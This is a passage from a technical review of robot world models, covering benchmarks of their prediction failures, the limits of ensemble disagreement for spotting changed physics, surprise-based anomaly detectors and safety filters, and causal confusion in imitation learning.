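| … new angle of the target mark | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| … new position of the target mark | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| … new velocity of the pusher | 16 | 16 | 14 |

DINO-WM lost most of its performance before anything in the scene changed. New object colours hardly lowered its score further, but the score was already low. PLDM could handle a pusher with a new shape but almost always failed when the pusher had a new colour.

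The percentages for the individual changes are all even numbers, which suggests 50 trials each. A success rate of 20 percent would then have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so many of the differences between these rows may be noise, but the drop from 51 to 6 percent is much too large to be noise.

LeWM still did well when the background was green or close to the original white, but it failed on most other colours. Background colour does not affect how the block moves, so a model that had learned only the mechanics would have been unaffected. The target mark is green, and Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies on the contrast between particular colours. LeWM also did well with a few irrelevant squares in the image but failed when there were many.

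Prediction error turned out to be a poor guide to which plans would fail. Maes and colleagues measured it for LeWM and PLDM on 256 runs in each of four settings, from the expert's training data to random-policy data with every property of the scene changed at once. Errors rose as the settings became less familiar. Within each setting, however, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. This fits the earlier point that a large error can be harmless and a small one can reverse a choice. A high average error may still reveal that conditions have changed, but an agent can only compute it after seeing what really happened. (The next section covers estimates of uncertainty that an agent can make beforehand.)

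### Grasps that succeed only in the model

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that compares predicted videos with real ones. It introduces the benchmark with a recording of a real robot whose gripper closes but misses a piece of fruit. Given the first image and the same commands, a video model generates a video of the gripper picking up the fruit.

The benchmark has 335 recordings of human hands and two kinds of robot picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts, about 40 percent of which fail. Each model receives the first image and the full sequence of actions, and generates the remaining images. A language model then checks whether statements about the real outcome, such as "the banana is on the table", are true of the generated images. A separate score measures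 how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths.

On the first 30 seconds of one robot's recordings, the model IRASim scored 79 out of 100 for predicting the arm's path and 29 for the objects' paths. Cosmos 3 scored 89 and 45. Every model scored lower for the objects than for the arm or hand, on every robot and on human hands. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the commands largely determine where the arm will go. To predict where an object will go, the model also has to predict the contact between gripper and object correctly.

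A model can predict a robot arm's movement accurately but get its effect on objects wrong, or the reverse. In one case, the predicted arm followed its real path closely, with a path score of 81, but the prediction showed a drawer still open that the real robot had closed. In another, the model correctly showed a towel in the gripper but placed the arm and towel far from their real positions.

Accuracy also fell as the predictions got longer. For the same robot, under human control, the scores were:

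| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole recording | Path, first 30 seconds | Path, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |

GE-Sim 2.0 receives its commands as images that mark where the gripper will be, which may explain its lead on paths. It had also trained on an earlier version of this robot, and some of its developers helped build the benchmark. Its lead in the overall score over the first 30 seconds fell from 20 points on this robot to 7 on a second kind. Duan and colleagues warn that the models differ in too many ways for such comparisons to establish causes.

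The outcome scores may be too high. To check, Duan and colleagues took 40 events and replaced the correct final image with an earlier one that contradicted the statement being tested. A perfect judge would have scored these images zero, but the score fell by only 68 percent on average.

The outcome score also counts wrongly predicted successes and wrongly predicted failures equally, so it doesn't show which are more common. The policy tests by Li and colleagues distinguish the two. Of their 240 simulated runs, 144 failed and 96 succeeded. Ctrl-World, which they tested for comparison, predicted success for 26 of the failures and failure for 13 of the successes. It therefore overestimated the average success rate by 5.4 percentage points, a much smaller bias than the fruit example might suggest.

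### Training on actions that nobody recorded

Li and colleagues attribute the bias to training data in which most demonstrations succeed. Suppose a gripper closes next to a piece of fruit in 100 recordings and picks it up in 98. A model that always shows the fruit rising is wrong in only two, and those two contain little information about what makes a grasp fail.

This explanation is plausible, but adding some failures may not be enough. In the training data that Duan and colleagues collected for one of their robots, about 20 percent of the attempts were failures or poorly executed. Models trained on these data still got many outcomes wrong, though without a comparison group we can't tell how much the failures helped.

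The DreamTrue model learns about failed actions without new recordings of them. After the model's ordinary training on recorded videos, Li and colleagues shift the end point of a recorded movement and calculate the joint movements the robot would need to reach it. The altered movement may miss the object, and the model generates several videos of what would happen next.

The model's predicted videos of altered movements have no real video to be compared with, but some mistakes are visible anyway, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it. Li and colleagues collected human judgments of such defects and trained a second model to detect them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the video model to produce fewer defects. For unaltered movements, the reward also includes similarity to the real video, which helps keep the model's predictions accurate.

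Three people judged the videos for 160 altered movements. The number with a defect in how the robot and objects interacted fell from 77 (48 percent) before this extra training to 10 (6 percent) afterwards. The number with defects in the objects themselves fell from 51 to 5. GE-Sim 2.0, the best existing model, had interaction defects in 12 videos without this training, so DreamTrue's final result is not clearly better.

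A video without visible defects can still be wrong, for example if it shows a convincing grasp when the real gripper would have missed the fruit by two millimetres. Detecting such errors requires comparing the video with real or simulated outcomes, as in the 240 policy runs. DreamTrue predicted success in 12 runs that failed, compared with 26 for Ctrl-World. DreamTrue's estimated success rates were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, and Ctrl-World's by 12.9.

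These last figures compare two different models, so they don't measure the effect of the extra training. DreamTrue had also trained on data from the simulator that Li and colleagues used for the test. Each of the 24 success rates came from ten runs, so an error of 7.1 points is less than one run in ten.

### When the policy reacts to the model's images

In the tests described so far, the video models only had to replay recorded actions. When a policy instead chooses its actions from the generated images, a wrong image can change what it does next. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models this way in *WorldFailBench*. Their main comparison used seven models, five policies and 20 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They ran each policy 50 times per task in the simulator, for 5,000 runs, and then ran the same policies inside each model from matching starting conditions. They also collected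 1,500 runs in another simulator and 400 on a real humanoid robot.

Within each task, Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the policies' success rates in the simulator and in each world model. The best model averaged 0.60 across tasks, and two of the seven models had negative averages. When they repeated the simulator runs, the correlation was 0.94, so chance differences between runs explain little of the shortfall.

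Ctrl-World averaged only 0.17 on this test, but Li and colleagues had measured a correlation of 0.86 for the same model, also on tasks from the simulator suite RoboTwin. The policies reacted to generated images in one test and not in the other, which probably explains part of the difference. The calculation also differed, because Li and colleagues pooled all their tasks. A model can get a high pooled correlation by predicting which tasks are harder, even if it can't predict which of two policies is better at a given task, which is what an engineer choosing between them for one job needs to know.

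The models were also unreliable at predicting why policies fail. Zhang and colleagues distinguished planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The models' estimates of how often each type occurs were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for repeated simulator runs. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed in 66 percent of simulator runs while grasping the small block and in 16 percent while placing it. In DreamDojo these figures were 6 and 46 percent, so an engineer who relied on it would have worked on placing rather than grasping.

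To test small changes in conditions, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They chose 60 pairs, then measured the simulator's success rates again with new runs, because selecting pairs for their large differences can favor those exaggerated by chance (the optimizer's curse).

In one case, a policy that always succeeded with a bottle turned to −60 degrees always failed at −80 degrees. Four of the seven models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across all 60 pairs, 95 percent of the models' predictions understated the size of the change.

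Zhang and colleagues point out that this can make a policy look more robust than it is. But a model in which a policy nearly always fails will also show little change between scenes. In the block-arranging task, the policy failed in 88 percent of simulator runs and in every run inside a model called BWM. The models therefore don't always overestimate a policy's success when it interacts with them, perhaps because distorted images also confuse the policy.

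### Longer runs and misleading scores

Ma and colleagues built the WMBench benchmark from 2,989 recordings of real robots doing eight kinds of task. A human operator controls the robot in about half of the recordings, and a policy controls it in the rest. They also collected 324,000 short generated segments from entries to a public competition, which make up roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete runs of 20 to 30 segments each. Human judges scored each run from 0 to 3. A run gets 3 if both the outcome and the movements match the real recording, and 1 if the arm broadly follows its commands in a stable video but the outcome is wrong.

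In separate 40-second tests, several general video models predicted the scene well at first, but their predictions then drifted from it. Ma and colleagues measured image accuracy in decibels, where a loss of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. The worst model fell from 14.1 decibels in the first eight seconds to 6.9 in the last eight, about a fivefold increase in squared error. Another model ended at 13.4 decibels, or at 17.4 with a memory of the first image and of earlier parts of the run. Ma and colleagues used this kind of memory in their own model, GigaWorld-1, and report that the model beat strong competitors by 14.9 percent on their main measure of agreement with real runs.

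They also compared the human scores with automatic ones. A measure of whether objects keep their appearance had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. A measure of whether the background stays the same had a correlation of −0.45, partly because a model can do well on it by producing a still picture and ignoring the robot's commands. A general vision-language model's ratings of how realistically the robot and objects interact had a correlation of −0.11. A similar model that Ma and colleagues trained on human scores did much better, matching the human score for 88 percent of videos. The ranking of world models can therefore depend on the measure, so an automatic measure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

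Even with a sound measure, we learn little about how well a model predicts unfamiliar situations if the test recordings were in its training data. In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their model with four published ones on 1,024 recordings of robots, and found that 1,015 of the recordings were in the training data of one competitor, RLVR-World. Their model still predicted the images more accurately than RLVR-World, so the overlap doesn't explain its lead. But RLVR-World's score mostly measures how well it reproduces recordings it was trained on.

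The benchmarks also test models on recorded actions or fixed policies, not with a planner that could exploit the models' mistakes. A model that wrongly predicts success for one in ten failed grasps might be good enough for comparing policies, but a planner could learn to choose those grasps.

Most of the reported tests change how a scene looks or where objects are. Maes and colleagues' platform can also vary friction and mass, but their published results on Push-T don't include such changes. A model that passed all these tests might recognize the robot's block on a green plastic table and still wrongly predict that it will stop after 13 centimetres.

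## Can an agent tell that its model no longer applies?

If the robot could tell that its prediction of 13 centimetres was unreliable, it could try a gentle test push first or wait for the technician. To detect the problem before acting, it needs an estimate of its model's epistemic uncertainty. The usual estimate is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models. MACURA, described earlier, uses this disagreement to determine when to end an imagined rollout, and other methods use it to penalize or avoid uncertain states.

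### How ensemble disagreement works

A designer builds an ensemble by training several copies of a model, each with different random starting parameters and often a different random sample of the data. All the copies then make a prediction for the same situation and action. Training makes these predictions similar when the data include many similar examples, but when there are few, each prediction depends on the copy's starting parameters and sample, so the predictions differ more.

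Suppose the robot has three models, trained on shoves between 0.4 and 0.5 metres per second. For a shove at 0.45, they predict slides of 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a shove at one metre per second, they predict 9, 13 and 17 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 4. The robot can therefore find out that the fast shove is risky without trying it. (If each model predicts a probability distribution instead of a single number, the width of the distributions represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between them represent epistemic uncertainty.)

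Suppose the robot practices fast shoves on the wooden table until all three models predict 13 centimetres. Then someone replaces the tabletop with slippery plastic that looks exactly like the wood. The models receive the same inputs, so all three still predict 13 centimetres, and they are wrong by 38 centimetres.

Disagreement may rise because a familiar situation is difficult, such as an off-centre push that sets the block spinning, or because the input is unfamiliar, such as an image of the table under a new lamp. But on the plastic table, the robot needs to detect a change in dynamics, where the same input leads to a different outcome. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, relate this to the standard statistical distinction between *covariate shift*, a change in how often each input occurs, and *concept shift*, a change in what follows from a given input. Disagreement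 depends on how common an input was in training, so it has no direct connection to concept shift. It could still respond indirectly, because a block that keeps sliding after the arm has stopped is itself an unusual input.

### Where disagreement is informative

Measures of this kind work fairly well when the test conditions resemble training. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video model on 200 simulated tasks and found three signals that predicted its errors on 9,000 new sequences from the same tasks. The first was the spread among predictions that a single model generates from different random noise, which is similar to ensemble disagreement but takes less compute. The second was how much a predicted internal state changed when it was turned into an image and encoded again. The third was how much a prediction still moved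 during the last steps of its generation. Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the error of the rollout.

Hansen and Wang first divided the signals by the usual amount of motion in the scene, because all three rise when a lot is moving. They argue that errors are concentrated where training data are thin, so for each of ten new tasks they collected 50 runs in places where the re-encoding signal was high. This raised a planner's average score from 0.28 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. Expert data raised it to 0.36, while data from random actions lowered it to 0.23. With three test episodes per task, the smaller differences may be noise.

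Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks prediction error on a simulated running robot. The ensemble had five predictors that shared one image encoder. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when a trained policy chose the actions, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. Random actions take the robot into less familiar situations, where a warning would be most useful.

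The result depended on the model family, though. In two other families, tested on situations ranging from familiar to unfamiliar, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42. Vakalis also tried combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. The combination was slightly better than disagreement alone in the first family and slightly worse in the other two, so a correction that works for one family may not work for another.

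### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

These tests all covered fairly short predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that over longer rollouts, disagreement can fall while the error grows. The paper studied the recurrent world model from earlier versions of Dreamer, which compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. The four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, hopping on one leg, and running with two different bodies.

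Berger and colleagues trained five agents per task and gave each agent an ensemble of five extra models that predict the next internal state. For every agent, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest ensemble disagreement and the ten with the highest. They then used the agent's world model to generate ten 50-step predictions from each state. To measure the error, they carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones.

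In rollouts from familiar starting states, the error grew while disagreement within the ensemble stayed low. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the same low level, although the error kept growing. High disagreement was therefore a correct warning that the first few predictions were risky, but disagreement did not reveal that the rollout had later gone wrong.

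Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, a region of internal states toward which the model's predictions tend to move. Suppose the block is about to fall off the edge, which the robot has rarely seen. The model might predict that the block moves back toward the middle of the table over the next few steps. All the ensemble's members then agree about what happens next, because they were trained on plenty of data about blocks in the middle, even though the real block is on the floor.

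The drift also affects reward estimates. A trained agent spends most of its time doing well, so in these tasks the familiar states tend to have high rewards. Rollouts that drifted toward these states predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. When the model received real images during the rollout, its reward predictions were accurate. An agent that learns from the uncorrected rollouts may therefore overestimate how much reward its behaviour will earn.

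For comparison, Berger and colleagues tested an ensemble that predicts positions and speeds directly, without images. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the warning persisted. Much of the confidence in ensemble disagreement comes from models of this kind. But the comparison covered only one task and used a different simulator. The evidence for the attractor is also mainly a two-dimensional picture of the internal states, which Berger and colleagues don't consider definitive. Khan and Šiljak found no such drift in another type of image-based model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps but became much worse at indicating which predictions were wrong.

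### A slippery floor

Unlike Berger and colleagues, Khan and Šiljak changed the physics. They used the Push-T task and the DINO-WM model from the previous section. DINO-WM's encoder is fixed, and its predictor estimates the next image's features (the encoder's output) from the last three frames and the action. They trained three predictors as an ensemble. They also trained a separate program to read the block's position from the features, so they could measure errors in pixels of block movement.

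When the physics did not change, disagreement was a fair guide to difficulty. Its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 after 15 imagined steps.

They then ran 200 pairs of simulations. The two runs in each pair were identical until the physics changed in one. The block in Push-T normally stops as soon as the pusher does, but in some pairs the floor became slippery and the block kept sliding. In others, the contact between pusher and block suddenly gained friction, or the block received a sudden shove of 80 pixels. The models received real images throughout and predicted one step ahead, so their predictions could adjust to the change. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged run. "Surprise" is the difference between the predicted features and those of the actual next image.

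| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Shove, at the moment it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, prediction error almost tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. The disagreement of 1.00 for the shove was unavoidable, since no earlier image could have shown that the shove was coming. But two steps later, when the images showed the displaced block, disagreement was 0.74. Disagreement rose most, to 1.13, when the lighting changed, although lighting has no effect on how the block moves.

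Khan and Šiljak also set an alarm threshold so that disagreement would exceed it in 5 percent of unchanged runs. On the slippery floor, the alarm went off in only 2 percent of runs, less often than when nothing had changed.

Disagreement normally rises when the block moves more, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have gone up for that reason alone. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, they found that disagreement fell by 14 to 45 percent.

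The problem is even worse than these results suggest for a planner that predicts a whole rollout from one image taken before the block moves. Its models receive the same inputs on either floor, so they disagree by the same amount, and no threshold on that disagreement can distinguish the floors.

### Why the models had nothing to disagree about

One possible explanation is that the encoder discards the evidence of slipperiness before the predictors can use it. But a small classifier that received the same three frames of features could rank a slippery case above a normal one 77 percent of the time. The features also locate the block to within about 3 pixels, while the block typically travelled 46 pixels over three frames on the slippery floor. (The classifier may have picked up on where the block ended up and not on how it slid, which Khan and Šiljak did not rule out.)

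Khan and Šiljak tested whether the predictors used the block's motion by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, so the block appeared stationary. On the slippery floor, this should have made predictions much worse, because the block's recent motion shows that it is sliding. Yet the error of the original DINO-WM model fell by 2.5 percent, and the errors of the three ensemble members rose by only 2 to 3 percent.

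Another version of the test replaced the two earlier frames with frames from a different run. This raised the error by 6 to 65 percent, so the predictors did use the content of the earlier frames, but they made almost no use of how the block had moved between them.

The cause is in the training data. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the next action are nearly enough to predict what comes next. A predictor gains very little by also tracking the block's motion. Friction was also the same in all the training runs, so there was no reason to represent it.

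Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more diverse ensemble to help, because none of its models use the information that distinguishes a slippery floor from a normal one. Different starting parameters or training samples change how a model extrapolates from the information it does use. Similarly, ten people who each see a single photograph of a block can't tell whether it is sliding, however different their opinions are. Khan and Šiljak instead recommend predictors that estimate properties such as friction from how objects have recently responded. Training with several levels of friction would probably help too, but only with changes in friction, not in properties that stayed fixed during training.

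The argument about diversity is a prediction they have not yet tested, for example by giving each ensemble member a different encoder. Their experiment covers only one task, one type of model and three ensemble members. Each member was trained for about 5 percent as many steps as the original DINO-WM, and better-trained members might disagree more or less overall. But every pair of members showed the same pattern as all three together, and the test with the motion removed worked the same way on the original model.

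An experiment with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) gives some independent support. Cao and Bansal trained a Dreamer model on normal driving, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement within an ensemble was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. But the gap between predicted and observed states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

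### Checking predictions against what happened

Surprise responded in both experiments because it uses the real outcome. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) had made detecting changed dynamics a separate research problem and introduced a set of tests and a baseline that monitors prediction errors. Later monitors also track prediction errors, often using a world model the agent learned in training.

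In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) have a trained agent keep predicting its next 16 observations. After those steps, they compute the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual observations. In a simulated walking task, this error rose after they increased gravity by 50 percent, and it peaked each time the walker fell. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick while it was flying, and the error peaked clearly, then returned to normal.

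A single threshold on the average error may not be enough, however. In another test, the error was about 0.4 while a simulated arm held a ball in place, and it rose to about 1.0 when Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the arm's elbow. But the error had reached 1.5 earlier in the run, when the arm was picking up the ball normally, so an alarm set high enough to ignore the pickup would have missed the fault. The speed of the elbow alone showed the fault much more clearly, and Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring individual variables or small groups of them.

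They also warn that the size of a prediction error does not show how dangerous it is. A car can easily correct for being slightly further along the road than predicted, but an error of the same size sideways could put it in the wrong lane.

### A detector without a tuned threshold

To choose a threshold, a designer needs some idea of the changes to expect. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid this by letting the model supply its own limit. Their detector compares four estimates of the current internal state. The full estimate uses both the agent's history and the new image. The others use only the history, only the image, or neither. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The detector raises an alarm unless

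D(full, history only) ≤ D(full, neither) − D(full, image only).

The left side is the surprise, which is how much the new image changes the model's prediction from history. The right side is the limit, which is how much closer the model gets to the full estimate with the image alone than with no information. Suppose D is 10 for the estimate made with neither history nor image, and 3 for the estimate made with only the image. The limit is then 7, so an ordinary surprise of 1 raises no alarm. If the block slides much too far, the surprise may rise to 8 and trigger one. A strange image can also lower the limit, because the model can no longer interpret the image without the history.

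Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this on altered Atari games, simulated robots and a small grid world. The false alarm rate was at most 1 percent in every unaltered environment. Danesh and Fern's method averaged about 30 percent on the Atari games and the robots, even with tuned settings.

The new detector caught some changes almost immediately, such as cars becoming invisible in a road-crossing game. Changes in physics often took longer to detect. Lower friction took 17 steps on average to detect under a walking figure and 60 under a humanoid. When the experimenters changed the damping of a four-legged robot, detection took around 100 steps, and the detector's scores distinguished changed conditions from normal ones barely better than chance. Danesh and Fern's method did no better on that robot.

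False alarms can also come from gaps in training. In the grid world, an agent had always walked through a door from left to right, so its model had never learned what the other side looked like. The detector flagged that view as new, although nothing about the door had changed. When training included both directions, the detector's accuracy in this test rose from 49 to 91 percent.

### From surprise to caution

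Cao and Bansal use surprise to adjust how cautious a robot is, not just to raise an alarm. Their robot has a *safety filter* that checks each action the ordinary policy proposes. The filter uses the world model to predict the next internal state and looks up that state's safety value, a learned estimate of whether the robot can still avoid failure from there. If the value is too low, a backup policy takes over.

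The filter fails if the world model's prediction is too optimistic. Cao and Bansal therefore use the lowest safety value among all internal states within some distance of the predicted one. This distance grows with the model's recent errors, so the filter rarely interferes while errors are small, but allows for worse outcomes and intervenes sooner as they grow.

They set the distance with *adaptive conformal inference*, a method for keeping the share of errors that exceed a limit close to a target. Let α be the target, αₜ the current setting and λ the step size. The limit is the value that a fraction αₜ of past errors exceeded. After each step, the method changes αₜ to

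αₜ + λ(α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise.

Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. A miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, for example from 0.20 to 0.16, so the limit moves from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. Each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss, which is the target rate.

The long-run rate of misses approaches the target no matter how the errors arise, even if the physics changes halfway through. With these settings, the rate is within 17 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.7 after 1,000. But Cao and Bansal also cap the distance, because states far from the prediction may not be physically possible. With the cap, their guarantee allows more misses and assumes that the new run resembles earlier calibration runs. It also covers only how often the error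 exceeds the limit, so it does not guarantee that the robot stays safe.

In the slippery zone, the growing error made the filter steer the car away in time. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to move a globe without knocking over a vase, Cao and Bansal's method had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When they gave the model delayed images or made it predict over the wrong time interval, an ensemble-based filter had the fewest failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Their own method completed the task most often. Ensemble disagreement can therefore cause too many interventions in one task and none in another.

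They also replayed recorded movements on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the tomato suddenly jerked out of the pan, both their filter and the ensemble-based filter prevented many failures. When the images were delayed, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the other methods.

### The evidence comes after the action

None of these monitors can warn the robot before the first bad outcome begins. Suppose the robot releases the block at one metre per second on the plastic table. After a tenth of a second, the block is only 1.5 centimetres ahead of the prediction, which could almost be ordinary scatter. After two tenths, it is 6 centimetres ahead, and the robot can be fairly sure something has changed. But the block has already left the arm, so it will still overshoot by 38 centimetres. A monitor that needs 16 predictions, at ten per second,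 would take 1.6 seconds, but the block stops after about one second.

The delay matters less when the agent can still correct its course, as the car did, or when it deliberately starts with a mild action, since a gentle push reveals the friction with little risk. But if the block is next to the edge, the first surprise may come when it falls. The agent can measure disagreement before it acts, which could rule out some risky shoves, but disagreement might not rise at all on the plastic table.

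### Detecting a change without knowing what to do

Even a timely and correct alarm doesn't tell the agent which action to take instead. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Haiyang Zhao (2026) measured the difference between detecting a change and adapting to it, using a simulated walker that learns from camera images. After training, the walker's torso was made three or five times as heavy. A simple detector, which measures how far the features of recent images are from those seen in training, ranked changed cases above normal ones at least 99 percent of the time. It also worked for torso weights that weren't used to set it up.

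The walker's return was about 26 with the heavier torso, compared with about 935 after a change in friction that the same controller could handle. Several obvious remedies failed. Penalizing risky plans did not improve control. Training the controller further lowered its return under the original conditions by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another. Applying a single correction in all conditions lowered that return by 410.

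The method that worked best leaves the original controller unmodified and trains a small additional network for each kind of change. This network adjusts the controller's actions and learns from pairs of better and worse actions recorded under the changed conditions. It raised the return by a statistically reliable 5 to 8 points without a clear loss under the original conditions, but a walker with a return of 34 is still failing at its task.

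The detector may have responded more to the walker's failure than to the extra weight. A return of 26 suggests that the walker could barely walk, and images of a walker on the ground were probably easy to distinguish from those seen in training. When the walker's motors were weakened instead, its return fell to about 63, but the simpler rule that decides whether to apply a correction classified 46 percent of the situations as normal. A correction network trained for the weaker motors lowered the return by a further 17 points, though the drop was not statistically significant.

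The features also contained little information about what had changed. Haiyang Zhao tried eight methods for telling familiar weights from new ones, and none did much better than chance. The system could detect abnormal conditions, but it could choose a correction only if a person had defined the kinds of change in advance.

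## Does robust behaviour require an accurate causal model of the world?

An alarm can signal that conditions have changed, but to choose a good action the robot also needs information about what the change will affect. Suppose the plastic tables in a workshop are shiny and slippery, and the wooden ones are dull and rough. A *predictive* model, which learns what tends to occur together, can use shine to estimate how far a block will slide. If someone then hangs a bright lamp over a wooden table, the table looks shiny and the model predicts a slide of 51 centimetres, but the block stops after 13.

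A *causal* model also describes what happens when something interferes with one of its variables. It is usually a *causal Bayesian network*, in which arrows run to each variable from its direct causes, and the variable's probability distribution depends on those causes. An *intervention* replaces the distribution of one variable and leaves the others unchanged. In the workshop, arrows run from the table's material to its shine and to its friction. The lamp changes only the shine, so a robot that has this model and knows about the lamp still expects 13 centimetres.

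Records from the old workshop don't show whether the material determines both a table's shine and its slipperiness or whether shine itself makes tables slippery. Both causal models fit the records equally well, and their predictions differ only when somebody changes the shine.

### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that an imitator can learn the wrong cause from good demonstrations, and that more information can make it perform worse. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the standard example, in which two models learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The first is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second is trained on the same images with the dashboard masked. The first model learns to brake when the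 light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

Suppose the driver brakes for 10 consecutive steps in every 100, and the light shows whether the driver braked at the previous step. The rule "brake if the light is on" agrees with the driver at 98 steps out of 100. It is wrong only at the step where braking begins and the first step after it ends. A rule that looks for pedestrians but misreads 5 percent of the images does worse on the recordings. Yet a car that follows the light rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because the light rule is right 98 percent of the time in those too.

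*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) analyses the hazard on the road as a *confounder*, a common cause of the braking and the light. De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes through targeted interventions, either by letting the imitator act or by asking the expert. If the car rolls toward a pedestrian with the light off and the expert says to brake, the light rule is clearly wrong. DAgger also collects such answers.

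Not everyone accepts the causal diagnosis. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier work attributed the failure to covariate shift, which arises because an imitator's actions affect its later inputs. The two descriptions seem compatible, since the light rule fails when the light no longer matches the hazard, and the imitator's own driving causes that mismatch. The 2026 paper also lists related problems, such as a driving policy that sees its own speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Each case has needed its own fix or burdensome queries to the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

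### What an agent must know to cope with every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must learn causal relationships to do well under a large enough set of distributional shifts. They measured how well an agent does by its *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable result.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" assumes that the world is a causal Bayesian network that includes all common causes and whose variables each have finitely many values. The agent makes a single decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The decision must not affect those variables, just as a diagnosis doesn't change the disease. The best decision must also depend on the probabilities of the variables' values, because otherwise an agent could do well while knowing nothing about the world.

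The demanding premise is that the agent must have low regret under every shift produced by a *local intervention* or a random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. The agent knows which shift has occurred, which makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs here it also needs when it has to work out the shift for itself.

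Under these premises, an observer who knows the utility function can reconstruct the causal network from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction covers every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility, including those the agent never observes. It is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent has small regret, the errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for "almost all" tasks. The only exceptions are finely balanced coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

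The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to give antibiotics to the patients on a ward. They are worth 1 for an infected patient and −1 for an uninfected one, because of side effects, and doing nothing is worth 0. Someone has vaccinated a share q of the patients, and all the others are certain to be infected. The doctor knows q but can't tell the patients apart. If a vaccinated patient has a probability p of infection, the antibiotics have an expected value of

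q(2p − 1) + (1 − q).

This is positive when q is small and, if p is below one half, negative when q is close to 1. It is zero at q = 1/(2 − 2p). If p is 20 percent, a perfect doctor stops prescribing when q passes 62.5 percent. An observer who sees the switch there can solve the equation for p and get 20 percent. The observer then replaces the vaccinated group with an unvaccinated one. If the doctor now switches at 83.3 percent, the infection rate without the vaccine is 40 percent, so the observer can infer from the doctor's decisions that the vaccine prevents half of the infections.

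A doctor with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between 56 and 69 percent. An observer who saw such a doctor switch at 62.5 percent could conclude only that p lies between 12 and 28 percent. For longer causal chains, the proof works backward from the utility. Once the observer knows how the utility's direct causes behave, similar switches reveal the causes of those causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the same intuition, that an agent must account for everything upstream of an outcome to control it despite disturbances.

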